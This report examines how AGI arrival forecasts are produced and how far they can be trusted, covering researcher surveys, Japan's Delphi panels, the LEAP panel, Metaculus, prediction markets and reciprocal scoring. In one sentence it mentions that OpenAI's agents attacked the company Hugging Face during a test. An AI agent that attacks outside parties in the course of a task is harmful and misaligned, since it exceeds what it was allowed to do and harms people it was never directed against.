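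The delay also lowers the probability that the same answers imply for 2045. If our imaginary researcher repeated her three answers at the end of 2026, the end of 2045 would be only 19 years away, and her probability for that date would be 48% instead of 53%.

Researchers have probably changed their minds since the December 2024 survey, though it's hard to know by how much. Between October 2023 and December 2024, the median forecast date shifted earlier by five years. At that rate, it would have reached 2034 or 2035 by September 2026. This estimate roughly indicates how much the survey's age could matter, but it shouldn't replace the published date, because the rate comes from just two surveys and the median had barely moved from 2016 to 2022.

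### Who doesn't answer

When nine in ten researchers don't reply to a survey, the replies alone put only loose limits on the average view of the whole group. Suppose the respondents give HLMI an average probability of 50% by some year. The average across everyone surveyed would be 5% if all the nonrespondents would have said 0%, and 95% if they would all have said 100%. Nobody thinks the nonrespondents are that extreme, but the case for trusting the result has to rest on what is known about them.

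For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues looked up the backgrounds of many people who hadn't answered and found that most groups had responded at similar rates. One exception was women, who were about two-thirds as likely to take part as researchers in general and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. Since women were only about a tenth of the people invited, their lower response rate can't have changed the results much.

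Researchers who did their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely as others to take part, and they expect HLMI earlier. In 2016, Asian respondents expected it in 30 years and North Americans in 74. A sample with a proportionate number of Asian-educated researchers would therefore give a somewhat earlier date.

Critics more often suspect that people who worry about AI fill in the survey to raise the alarm. AI Impacts accepts that AI safety researchers are probably keener to take part, but argues that there are too few of them to affect the results much. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had taken a particular interest in the effects of smarter-than-human machines. Grace's best evidence is that respondents who had hardly thought about the subject gave the same median estimate of extinction risk as everyone else.

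That reply concerns extinction, and someone could be typical on that question but unusual on dates. The effect on dates can be bounded, however. In 2023 the average probability of HLMI by 2047 was 50%. Even if the 10.3% who were especially interested had all said 100%, the remaining 89.7% would have averaged (50 − 10.3) / 0.897, or 44%. At two percentage points a year, leaving out the especially interested group would move the 50% date back by about three years, which is small compared with the effect of changing the question format.

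Some researchers refuse because they object to the survey. A tiny informal poll suggested to Grace that these objectors might make up about 10% of those who don't reply, though she doubts the share is that high. The absence of company researchers seems a bigger problem for estimating when AGI will arrive. Leaders of those companies are among the people who expect AGI soonest, and nobody knows how far their researchers agree.

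### The survey behind the November 2026 headlines

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in early November that more than half of the researchers in a new survey wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. The figures match the Cybernews poll of 103 researchers. According to Alliancy's French report on the poll, *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, nearly 40% wanted slower development and another 15.7% wanted a temporary pause, about 55% in total. A quarter wanted to keep the current pace.

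The 15.7% who wanted a pause were about 16 people. Even if Cybernews had picked its researchers at random, a 55% result from a sample this size would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so it couldn't establish that a majority of the field wants to slow down. The press accounts don't give the number of people Cybernews invited. Cybernews accepted anyone who had contributed to a paper on AI, including papers that hadn't been peer-reviewed.

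The poll also asked when AGI would arrive, and its respondents gave much earlier dates than AI Impacts' did. In addition to the 46.6% who thought AGI already existed or would arrive within two years, Playtech reports that 19.4% expected it in three to five years, for a total of 66%. The median respondent therefore expects AGI around 2029, about 13 years before the HLMI date from December 2024.

Much of that difference must come from the definitions, because the respondents who thought AGI was already here could hardly have said the same of HLMI. The rest could come from the sample or from nearly two years of progress, but the poll is too small to separate the two.

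Some of the 52.4% who thought that AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough presumably expect that breakthrough soon. The 66% and the 52.4% add up to more than 100%, so at least 18% of the researchers gave both answers.

Earlier surveys found less support for slowing down. In December 2024, AI Impacts asked respondents which worldwide pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic. Portfolio reports that 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. In the survey that Tech Brew covered, four in ten researchers said AI shouldn't be developed as quickly as possible, and 29% thought it should.

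Opinion may well have changed since then. Cybernews began its survey on 1 October 2026, less than three weeks after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down, and less than three months after OpenAI's agents attacked the software company Hugging Face during a test. But the three surveys differed in their questions and respondents. AI Impacts could measure any change properly by repeating its 2024 question.

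### Whether AI researchers are good forecasters

People who know how to build AI systems don't necessarily know when someone will build much better ones. A researcher who works on making image classifiers more efficient may have no special knowledge of how much companies will spend on computing in 2035, or of how long robots will take to learn plumbing.

The survey answers give some reason to doubt the forecasts. Researchers answer differently when asked for a probability instead of a year, and forecasts differ by 44 years between researchers who studied on different continents. Neither factor should matter if researchers have good evidence about the date. They disagree just as widely about narrower events. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2025 survey that asked whether AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous math problems, by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave it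 an 81% chance, and another quarter gave it 30%.

People who don't build AI can also predict earlier dates than experts do. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours or more. The median expert said 2030 and the median superforecaster said 2028. These experts are a different group from the authors AI Impacts surveys, and the difference in forecasts doesn't prove that either LEAP group is right, but it is a reason not to assume that technical expertise settles the question. The surveys' shorter-term predictions, such as when AI would be able to write a hit song, can be tested more fairly because some of the predicted dates have passed.

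In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace writes that there is little reason to think the forecasts highly reliable and that people should treat them as rough estimates. She defends them on the grounds that governments have to guess anyway. A minister who decides to regulate AI now, or to wait ten years, is implicitly assuming a date, and the guesses of a few thousand fairly well-informed people are often better than the minister's own.

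The surveys are better than an unstated guess, but planners usually have other options that are better than a guess too. The surveys are good evidence that researchers as a group now expect HLMI much sooner than they did in 2022, because their answers to the same questions have changed. They are weak evidence that HLMI will arrive in 2042 rather than 2035 or 2055. Each respondent spends about 15 minutes on the whole questionnaire, which covers much more than dates, and never has to defend an answer to a colleague who disagrees.

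## Consulting experts in repeated rounds

A Delphi survey, unlike the AI Impacts surveys, puts the same questions to the same experts at least twice and shows them the group's answers in between. Japan's government has used the method since 1971 to forecast thousands of technologies, so the method has a much longer record than any survey about AGI.

### How a Delphi survey works

Suppose an organiser wants to know when a robot will be able to cook a family dinner in a kitchen it has never seen.

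1. The organiser recruits experts, who each answer alone. Nobody sees whose answer is whose, so a junior engineer can contradict a famous professor without starting a row. Cuhls (2016), in *Shaping the Future*, a history of Japan's surveys, counts this as one of the method's attractions there.
2. The organiser sends everyone a summary, typically the median date and the range that contains the middle half of the answers. Some organisers also pass on the experts' reasons.
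3. The experts answer the same question again. They can change their dates or keep them.
4. The organiser stops when the answers have settled, or after a number of rounds fixed in advance.

Here are five invented experts who each respond to the summary by moving halfway towards the median.

| Expert | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Dev | 2032 | 2036 |
| Elif | 2036 | 2038 |
| Femi | 2040 | 2040 |
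| Greta | 2048 | 2044 |
| Hugo | 2060 | 2050 |
| **Median** | 2040 | 2040 |
| **Middle half** | 2036–2048 | 2038–2044 |

The middle half now spans six years instead of twelve, so the group looks twice as sure. If the robot arrives in 2046, the median was six years too early in both rounds, but only the first round's range included the correct year. The individual experts' average error fell from 9.2 years to 6, but a planner who reads only the median and the range is worse off after the second round.

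The median could not have moved in this example, because it stays where it is as long as everybody moves towards it and nobody crosses it. For the group's forecast to improve, at least one expert has to cross the old median. The median itself gives them no reason to, but a persuasive argument might, though a bad one could move the median as easily as a good one. If Greta had written that no robot hand can yet peel a hot potato, and had persuaded Elif and Femi to say 2047, the median would have moved to 2047, only a year off.

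A real-time Delphi replaces the rounds with a website where experts can read what others have written and revise their own answers at any time until a deadline. This is quicker, and the organiser doesn't have to persuade people to return for a second round. But an expert who answers on the first day and doesn't return sees almost no feedback, while one who arrives in the last week can read everybody else's views before forming their own. With rounds, the organiser has a record of what the experts thought before the feedback and can measure how it changed their answers.

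### What Japan's panels say about AI

Japan has run a national Delphi survey about every five years since 1971. NISTEP, a research institute of the science ministry, took over with the fifth, published in 1992. The twelfth survey covers about 836 topics in eight fields and looks ahead to 2055, according to NISTEP's invitation to take part, *第12回科学技術予測調査（デルファイ調査・第１回アンケート）へのご協力のお願い* (2024). Committees of experts wrote the topics. The first round ran from 20 June to 31 July 2024, and NISTEP planned a second round, open only to first-round respondents, for mid-August to mid-September. Kurogi (2025) reports in *第12回科学技術予測調査* that NISTEP published the results in May 2025.

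In *生成AIや人工知能に関するデルファイ調査検索による科学技術予測の推移*, NISTEP researchers Kishimoto and Tomizawa (2025) searched the topics of all twelve surveys for "AI" or "artificial intelligence". These topics from the twelfth survey come closest to general AI or its consequences.

| Topic | Importance score |
|---|---|
| AI creates new work and halves working hours | 86 |
| General-purpose AI that is better than specialists | 79 |
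| Social agreement on the relationship between AI and people | 79 |
| Measures to deal with a singularity in which AI surpasses humans | 78 |
| AI that proposes protocols for scientific experiments | 73 |
| AI that forms hypotheses, then tests and proves them | 72 |

Respondents also estimated when each topic would come about, but Kishimoto and Tomizawa compare only importance, which is a poor guide to what the panel expects. In the eleventh survey, MEXT, the science ministry, asked how important each topic was to Japan for achieving a desirable society in 30 years' time. The lowest-scoring AI topic, at 62, described a society in which AI can automate most work and about 30% of the working generation does not work. Respondents may have scored it low because they thought it unlikely or because they disliked it.

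NISTEP's *The 11th Science and Technology Foresight* (2019) reports that respondents expected about 90% of its 702 topics to be in use in society by 2035. They expected agricultural robots that replace humans to be technically possible in 2026 and in use in 2029, and they expected AI, robots and connected devices to end labour shortages in farming in 2031.

In its tenth survey, NISTEP asked respondents whether a topic would ever come about, and those who said it would then named a year. NISTEP published the median of those years. A NISTEP date, like LEAP's 2050, is therefore not the year by which the panel gives an event a 50% chance. Suppose 100 experts consider general-purpose AI, 60 of them name a year with a median of 2035, and the other 40 answer "never" or "don't know". NISTEP would publish 2035, though only 30 of the 100 said it would arrive by then. Respondents also gave a single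 year rather than a probability, so the published range shows only how much they disagree.

The number of AI topics has risen and fallen with interest in AI. Kishimoto and Tomizawa found 13 in the fourth survey (1987), 14 in the fifth and 10 in the sixth. The count then fell to five, one and finally none in the ninth survey (2010), before rising to six in 2015, 29 in 2019 and 44 in the twelfth. AI's share of all topics was 1.2% in 1987 and about 5% in the twelfth survey. The first peak coincides with the AI boom of the 1980s, and the second with the one that began around 2010. Committees choose topics a few years before NISTEP publishes the answers, so each survey reflects the level of interest at that earlier time.

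The content has changed too. Topics from the first peak include a hybrid intelligence made by joining computer chips to living cells, which four surveys in a row listed, and a chip that understands emotions. Recent topics mostly describe products people might buy, such as systems that help diagnose patients or that design infrastructure.

The count for 2010 is zero partly because the search covered only two terms, and a topic about machine translation, for example, might contain neither. But the zero also shows a weakness of the method, since experts can only date events that a committee has listed. In 2010, as the current boom was starting, no committee listed anything it called AI, so a planner who consulted that survey would have found no forecast for AI as such.

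Even in the twelfth survey, respondents rated other research topics as more important than AI. The science journalist Koiwai (2026) reports that the five rated highest were battery recycling, three kinds of flood or weather technology, and protection of control systems and connected devices against intruders.

### What a second round does to the dates

NISTEP tested the effect of repetition in its tenth survey, which asked about 932 topics in September 2014 and again that October. Yokoo and Koshiba (2016), in *第10回科学技術予測調査 分野別科学技術予測の詳細分析*, found that the median date moved for about 20% of topics, usually two or three years later. The range of answers narrowed for about half of them. Opinions on a topic's importance and on which policies would help hardly changed.

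Most individuals didn't change their dates either. Asked when a topic would become technically possible, respondents repeated their first answer 85% of the time, moved closer to the most common answer 11% of the time, and moved further from it about 5% of the time. Real experts are therefore much less likely to move toward the group than the invented ones above, nearly all of whom do.

Yokoo and Koshiba conclude that repetition made respondents more cautious, and that first-round answers are slightly optimistic. Their figures suggest that some of the movement was only a preference for round numbers. After the first round, 120 topics had a median date of 2023 or 2024 for technical feasibility. In the second round, 62 of those medians moved to 2025, while 265 of the 362 already at 2025 didn't move. Respondents who first wrote 2023 may have switched after seeing that many others had written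 2025, because they thought a two-year difference was too small to defend.

A preference for round numbers can't explain all the changes, because 2020 is also a round number, and of the 245 topics with a first-round median of 2020, 106 moved later and only nine moved earlier. Respondents seem to have reconsidered whether so much could happen in six years. Only checking the topics against events could show whether they were right to do so.

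Only 45% of the test's first-round respondents (1,933 of 4,309) answered the second round, whereas earlier surveys had kept more than 80%. Yokoo and Koshiba found that the first-round answers of people who stayed and people who left generally differed by more than the results of the two rounds did. Dropouts alone can therefore change the result of a second round. But among people who answered both rounds, the ranges still narrowed for 40–50% of topics, so feedback also has an effect of its own.

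The panels are less expert than their size suggests. In the tenth survey, the average topic received 64 answers in the first round and 29 in the second. About six in ten respondents rated their own expertise on the topic as low. People who know little about a subject have good reason to move towards the group's answer, but if most of the group also knows little, they will often be copying guesses.

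Convergence can also hide minority views that turn out to be right. Shortly before physicists discovered high-temperature superconductors in 1986, NISTEP's predecessors ran a survey in which some comments hinted at an early breakthrough, but the combined result did not reflect them. In *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*, Yokoo (2011) describes an even clearer case, in which experts in the sixth survey predicted that cloning livestock from ordinary body cells would become possible in 2015. Scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in February 1997, just after the experts had filled in the questionnaire. If a few AI researchers have seen evidence that general AI is close, a Delphi median will hide their view in the same way.

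NISTEP was concerned enough about convergence between rounds to base its main analysis of the tenth survey on first-round answers. It returned to second-round results for the eleventh survey, in which 5,352 of the 6,697 first-round respondents (80%) answered again.

### Whether 70% of the forecasts came true

For its ninth survey, NISTEP asked panels of experts to review the topics from its first five. Yokoo reports that about 70% of those topics had come true at least in part. The successes include a worldwide network for booking transport and hotels, which experts foresaw in 1971, and a system for searching libraries of text, pictures and films, which they foresaw in 1992. Other topics failed because alternative technologies overtook them. The panels gave this reason for ISDN, a telephone-based data network that experts in 1992 expected to link almost every country by 2004.

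A topic counted as partly realised if some of its contents had come true, or if it had come true from some points of view but not others. Partly realised topics make up most of the 70%. *科学技術予測調査の実現率に関する調査*, a Japanese study of the same record, gives the verdicts on each survey's topics about 20 years after experts wrote them.

| Survey | Year of verdict | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised | At least partly |
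|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1989 | 28% | 36% | 36% | 64% |
| Second | 1994 | 21% | 63% | 16% | 84% |
| Third | 1999 | 20% | 51% | 29% | 71% |
| Fourth | 2004 | 16% | 55% | 29% | 71% |
| Fifth | 2009 | 10% | 58% | 32% | 68% |

The last column shows no steady trend, but the share of topics fully realised fell with each survey. In the fifth survey, 68% of topics counted as successes, but only 10% had been fully realised and the other 58% partly.

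A forecast can be judged partly realised even when most of it has not come true. Take an invented topic: "By 2005, most homes have a robot that cleans, cooks and looks after elderly relatives." A judge could call this partly realised because some homes have a robot vacuum cleaner. The same could happen with the twelfth survey's "general-purpose AI that is better than specialists". AI systems already beat specialists at some tasks, so a generous judge could call it partly realised today, while a strict one could wait decades to do so.

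Judges seem to differ in strictness. Judges in 1994 found that 84% of the second survey's topics had come true at least in part, but Cuhls gives 68% for the same survey. Once a technology is realised, it seldom stops being so, and different standards are therefore the most likely explanation. The 16-point gap is larger than most of the differences between surveys.

The panels also did not compare the predicted year with the actual one, because it is often hard to say exactly when a technology arrived. A topic that experts expected in 1985 and that appeared in 2008 therefore counts as a success. This makes the 70% almost irrelevant to AGI forecasts, which are mostly arguments about dates. It can also hide repeated delays. Every survey has included a way to stop cancers from spreading, and Yokoo notes that every survey has also postponed it. In the ninth, experts expected such a drug to reach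 general clinical use by 2032.

The share of full successes could have fallen without the experts getting worse. The Japanese study points out that later surveys contained more topics about how widely people would use a technology, which judges find hard to call fully realised, but this can explain only a little of the fall. Such topics rose from 19% of the first survey to 27% of the fifth. Even if none of them ever counted as fully realised, and the success rate for all other topics stayed the same, the share of full successes would have dropped from 28% to about 25%, rather than to the actual 10%.

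A better explanation is that the fifth survey's questions were harder. In the same study, topics that experts expected relatively soon made up 24% of the first survey but less than 2% of the fifth, and Yokoo found that such topics came true more often than others. Without a record of how hard the questions were, a realisation rate reveals little about the experts who answered them.

Cuhls goes further and argues that counting realisations is the wrong way to judge these surveys. Their purpose is to shape the future, and a forecast can come true because the government acted on it. After the first survey, ministries clearly signalled to companies that they should bet on the fax machine. A forecast can also fail because officials read it and stopped funding the technology, which might be a good result. This is a reasonable defence of the surveys as a way to plan research, but it also means that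 the realisation rate cannot show that Delphi dates are reliable. Yokoo and Koshiba come close to using it that way when they take a rate of about two-thirds as a sign that the method is useful.

### The Millennium Project's study of AGI

The Millennium Project, an international network of futures researchers, used a real-time Delphi to study AGI. It defined AGI as a general-purpose AI that can learn, edit its own code and act autonomously on novel problems, with strategies at least as good as humans'. The code-editing requirement is unusual and would exclude a system that could do every office job but could not edit its own code.

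The Millennium Project's first phase, *Transition from Artificial Narrow (ANI) to Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Governance* (2023), collected the views of 55 people it calls AGI leaders, from the United States, China, the United Kingdom, the European Union, Canada and Russia. It did not use the Delphi method. The 55 include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the sceptic Gary Marcus, a doctoral student and a science fiction writer. Not all of them filled in a questionnaire; the project took the views of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, from YouTube and the company's blog. The Dubai Future Foundation and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, paid for this phase, and two of the 55 were affiliated with the institute.

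The leaders considered 22 questions. The first was how AI might develop from today's systems into AGI. They could include dates in their answers but weren't asked to. Most of the other questions were about control, such as what powers would be needed to enforce a treaty and whether AGIs should have rights. Several contained assumptions. For example, the question of how to manage "the international cooperation necessary" for a global governance system is hard to answer for a respondent who doubts that the world needs one.

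In the second phase, the Millennium Project turned the leaders' answers into proposals and put them to a wider panel. Its branches around the world recruited politicians, international lawyers, diplomats, futurists and ethicists as well as AGI experts, according to *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024). Participants could return to the site as often as they liked between 15 November and 31 December 2023 to read comments and edit their own.

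The project counts 338 people from 65 countries who signed in, but 109 of them only wanted to look and answered nothing. The real panel was the other 229, who gave 2,109 answers, or about nine each. They were people the network already knew or could easily reach. Recruiting this way is sensible for gathering ideas, but it gives no basis for saying what politicians or diplomats in general think.

The panelists rated 41 possible requirements for governing AGI and five models of global governance, and could describe their own model in response to a final question. They were not asked when AGI would arrive. The ratings measure how much the panel liked each proposal, so they can't be checked against later events the way a predicted date can. The project later used both phases as material for scenarios.

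The project's reasoning uses dates as assumptions. In 2023 it wrote that some developers thought AGI possible in as little as ten years. It added that agreeing on, designing and starting a global governance system would probably also take ten years, so work should begin at once. By April 2024 it was writing that many AGI experts believed AGI could exist in three to five years, which would be between 2027 and 2029. A governance system that took ten years from 2023 would not be in place until 2033.

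## Using forecasting panels and open platforms

Forecasting panels and platforms try to make accuracy matter to participants, whereas respondents to the AI Impacts and Delphi surveys can be wrong by twenty years without consequence. The same people forecast repeatedly, giving probabilities for events that will be settled within the next few months or years, and they often write down their reasons. The organiser scores their forecasts against what happened and gradually learns whose to take seriously.

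The best-known score is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster privately thinks there is a 70% chance that Madrid will have a driverless taxi service by next Christmas. Here is the score she can expect if she reports that figure or a different one.

| She reports | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't | Expected score |
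|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

More generally, someone who thinks an event has probability *p* and reports *r* expects a score of *p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*². This is smallest when *r* = *p*, so she does best by reporting the probability she believes. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule.

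The scoring rule works only if the organiser pays people according to their scores. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, 2021) points out that most real contests give prizes only to whoever ranks highest. The Madrid forecaster might then do better to report 100%, because the 0.09 score from a cautious forecast is unlikely to beat a thousand rivals.

### Who sits on LEAP

The Forecasting Research Institute launched LEAP in June 2025 and plans to run it for at least three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) counts 339 experts who completed at least one of the first three surveys. Of these, 119 work on AI policy, 76 are computer scientists, 76 work in the AI industry and 68 are economists. The panel also includes 1,400 members of the public and 60 superforecasters, most of whom earned that title by finishing in the top 2%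 of a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence agency.

Panellists receive a wave of five or six questions roughly once a month. Each question comes with background information, past data and the rules for resolving it. Experts earn $2,000 for a full year and superforecasters $1,000, and the institute gives further prizes for accuracy and for the best written explanations. It keeps the criteria for judging explanations secret so that nobody can write to please the judges. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each wave and the median superforecaster 90, compared with about 15 minutes for the whole AI Impacts questionnaire.

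The institute chose experts whom policymakers would be likely to consult. Of the 4,013 it listed, 280 (7%) took part, and it also accepted people whom invitees had recommended. Such a low response rate raises the same concern as in the AI Impacts surveys, so the institute weights the answers. For example, many people in the effective altruism movement worry about AI, and 28% of respondents had ties to the movement, compared with 14% of the people first invited. Giving those respondents a weight of 0.5 and everyone else a weight of about 1.2 would restore the original balance. Adjusting for several such traits at once barely changes the institute's main results.

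Weighting works less well for company researchers. Staff of the leading AI labs made up 18% of the original list but only 8% of respondents, so the institute counts each lab respondent about twice. Fewer than 30 people represent all the lab staff on the list, and their views may differ from those of the staff who declined to join.

LEAP can also separate experts' own uncertainty from their disagreement with each other, which the combined AI Impacts curve can't, because on many questions each panellist gives a range as well as a central estimate. Suppose Omar's forecast centres on 2035 and Petra's on 2055, each with a standard deviation of five years. Their own uncertainty contributes a variance of 5² = 25. Their central dates each lie ten years from the midpoint, so their disagreement contributes 10² = 100, or 80% of the total of 125. Across LEAP's first three waves, Murphy and colleagues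 found that disagreement accounted for 51% of the variation and experts' own uncertainty for the rest.

Some LEAP results are easy to misread. In the first wave, the institute described three scenarios for AI progress by 2030 and asked what percentage of panellists would choose each one as the best match. The average answer for "rapid progress" was 23%, which the institute reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. A forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025), correctly objected that a share of votes is not a probability. If every panellist were certain that 23% of the panel would vote for "rapid", the average answer would be 23%, but they would all be certain that another scenario would get more votes. The institute has since changed the wording.

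### The wave of April and May 2026

The eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, produced the AGI dates discussed earlier, with conditional medians of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The experts' 25% and 75% dates, 2039 and 2065, appear to be the median answers to separate questions. If so, the 26-year gap between them reflects how unsure a typical expert is and does not measure how much the experts disagree. The three-year difference between the experts' and superforecasters' medians is small by comparison.

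The Forecasting Research Institute reported no earlier AGI date to compare with these, but it did repeat a question from summer 2025 in which panellists rated the likely impact of AI by 2040 on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans.

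| Average expected level | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

The expert and superforecaster rows cover only the 264 people who answered both times, so a change in membership can't explain the rise. The rise is modest, though. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% went up by more than one level and 11% went down by more than one. Superforecasters moved about twice as far as experts and nearly caught up with them.

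The Forecasting Research Institute's summary doesn't give the panellists' reasons for choosing 2050 or 2047. But in answer to open questions from Murphy and colleagues in 2025, they had already named weaknesses in current AI, including made-up facts, shallow reasoning, a lack of long-term memory, and a limited ability to generalise or to keep learning. Each could delay an AI that has to beat nine in ten professionals. Panellists also listed barriers to adoption, such as cost, regulation and difficulty fitting AI into existing systems. These matter less for the AGI date, because LEAP's definition doesn't require employers to buy the system.

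On one question, an AI nearly reached the experts' median forecast for the end of 2026 before the wave closed. The institute asked how long a software task any AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by then, measuring length by the time a skilled human would need. The record at the start of the wave was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos to its results, at 3 hours and 6 minutes. The panel had expected the record to take about eight months to double, but it doubled on METR's chart within three weeks.

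This makes the experts' longer-range forecast for the same measure look slow. Their median date for reaching eight hours was 2030, although eight hours is less than one and a half doublings beyond the May record. The superforecasters' date of 2028 is easier to defend. One fast result does not refute either forecast, since progress could stall, but a planner can learn more from a miss like this than from the 2050 date, which nobody can check for decades.

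### How Metaculus arrives at a date

Anyone can forecast on Metaculus. For a question about a date, each person enters a probability distribution rather than a single year. Metaculus takes everyone's latest forecast, gives more weight to recent ones, and combines them into one distribution. Newspapers quote the median of that distribution.

Suppose that two years ago nine people gave AGI a 30% chance of arriving by 2035 and haven't updated their forecasts since, and a tenth person gives it 60% today. A plain average is 33%. If the new forecast counted nine times as much as each old one, the average would be 45%. Giving recent forecasts more weight keeps the figure up to date, but it also means that the 1,800 forecasters shown on the AGI pages don't count equally, and a fairly small number of active people can move the median.

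Unlike LEAP's date, the Metaculus median needs no conversion, because forecasters can assign probability to dates beyond the end of the scale. In an older copy of the Metaculus question on the "first general" system, 1.7% of the probability falls after 2199. The median has moved both earlier and later over time.

| Reading | Median for the first general AI system |
|---|---|
| When 1,499 people had forecast | April 2030 |
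| 26 February 2026 | April 2033 |
| 15 March 2026 | September 2032 |
| Late October 2026 | November 2030 |

The move from 2030 to 2033 fits the findings of FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting company that tracks predicted AGI dates. The company reports that the Metaculus community moved its forecast later between 2025 and 2026. Most of the individual forecasters it follows did the same, but all those who updated between January and April 2026 moved their dates earlier.

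The reasons are harder to follow than in LEAP. The median moved seven months closer in the 17 days between Longterm Wiki's February and March copies of the page. Both copies show 650 comments, so apparently no one posted an explanation for the change.

The median for "weakly general" AI has moved much less recently. It was October 2027 in an older copy of Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, when 1,523 people had forecast, and September 2027 in late October 2026. Over the same period, the range containing the middle half of the probability narrowed from more than six years to about three. The median was far less stable in the past. The Decoder, a technology news site, once reported that it had moved from October 2042 to January 2026 in about a year. January 2026 has now passed and the question is still open. That alone doesn't prove the forecasters wrong,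 but a shift of nearly 17 years in such a short time suggests that they had little basis for either date.

### Small teams and prediction markets

Some groups are much smaller and discuss their forecasts together. Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with strong records, met on 21 January 2023 to update its AGI estimates at the request of the research group Epoch. Samotsvety (2023) defined the arrival of AGI as the point when a system is first able to pass an adversarial Turing test against a person in the top 5% who can consult experts. In this kind of test, the judges try hard to identify the machine. A small team can debate every assumption more easily than 1,800 strangers can. But its members also influence one another, and this estimate predates almost everything that forecasters now debate.

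Prediction markets use bets instead of discussion. A contract might pay $1 if a stated event happens, so a price of 60 cents suggests a probability of about 60%. This works reasonably well for events a few months away, such as a company releasing a model by December, if enough people trade and the rules are clear.

The price is much harder to read as a probability for 2045. For example, a contract bought at the end of 2026 might pay $1 on 31 December 2045 if AGI has arrived by then. A trader who thinks this 60% likely could instead put the money into bonds at 4% a year, which would multiply it by 1.04¹⁹, or about 2.1. The contract is therefore worth only $0.60 / 1.04¹⁹, or about 28 cents, to that trader. Reading this price as a probability would give 28%, less than half the trader's estimate.

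AGI would also affect the value of the winnings. Winners could not collect after a catastrophe caused by AGI, and an extra dollar would matter less to them if AGI made everyone rich. Both possibilities make people less willing to bet on AGI, however likely they think it is. Traders can sell long before 2045, but then they are partly betting on what other traders will pay.

Play-money markets avoid the bond problem but give people less reason to be careful. Manifold's copy of the Metaculus question shows an expected year of 2036, later than any Metaculus median in the table above. The two sites' forecasts may differ less than this suggests, because an expected year is an average, and a few very late dates can pull an average well past the median.

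### Rewarding a forecast for 2045

An organiser who asks today for the probability of AGI by the end of 2045 has to wait 19 years to calculate the forecasters' Brier scores. Planners who wanted the forecast will have made their decisions long before then, and a prize paid so far in the future gives forecasters little reason to spend extra time on the question now.

It is sensible to look for people who do well on short-term questions and trust them on long-term ones, though someone who can predict next year's test scores may have no special insight into the 2040s. Murphy and colleagues mix the two kinds of question in LEAP, partly to see whether the most accurate short-term forecasters expect a different long-term future. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) review other signs of skill that organisers can use when results are years away, including forecasters' behaviour and how their judgements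 relate to those of their peers.

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes scoring tournament forecasters on how well they predict one another's judgements. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) had already tested a way to do this. The organiser recruits forecasters with strong records and splits them into two teams that can't communicate with each other. Each person predicts the other team's median forecast and earns more the closer they get.

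In a hypothetical round, participants estimate the probability of AGI by the end of 2045. Each starts with $100 and loses ten cents times the square of the gap, in percentage points, between their answer and the other team's median.

| Forecaster | Team | Answer | Other team's median | Squared distance | Prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | North | 35% | 60% | 625 | $37.50 |
| Jonas | North | 50% | 60% | 100 | $90.00 |
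| Kofi | North | 80% | 60% | 400 | $60.00 |
| Lena | South | 45% | 50% | 25 | $97.50 |
| Marek | South | 60% | 50% | 100 | $90.00 |
| Nadia | South | 65% | 50% | 225 | $77.50 |

The organiser can pay these prizes the same day. The organiser hopes Kofi will reason that the other team, which he knows is skilled and hard-working, will probably find the same evidence he does. If he does, his best guess at their answer will be his own best estimate of the truth.

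Karger and colleagues accept that rewarding forecasters for matching each other's answers can fail. They imagine three people estimating how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century, who win only if their answers match. They win if they all say 500 million after serious modelling, but also if they all say 100 million after a quick search, or say zero without making any effort. Karger and colleagues suggest including at least one person whom the others know to be conscientious. The others then have to do the work too, because they can't otherwise match a careful answer.

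Reciprocal scoring depends on careful forecasters reaching the same answer, which is doubtful for AGI because similar experts disagree widely about it. If forecasters can't predict what the other team will conclude from careful work, they may settle on a number that everybody can look up, such as the Metaculus median. Reciprocal scoring would then reward them for copying it.

Private information creates another problem. Karger and colleagues consider a forecaster who finds an obscure article in a foreign language. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding it too, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, so the forecaster should use what it says. But suppose Kofi said 80% because he works at an AI company and has seen an unreleased model. His counterparts can't learn what he saw, however many of them there are. If he expects them to say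 60%, he can raise his prize from $60 to $100 by ignoring what he saw and answering 60% too.

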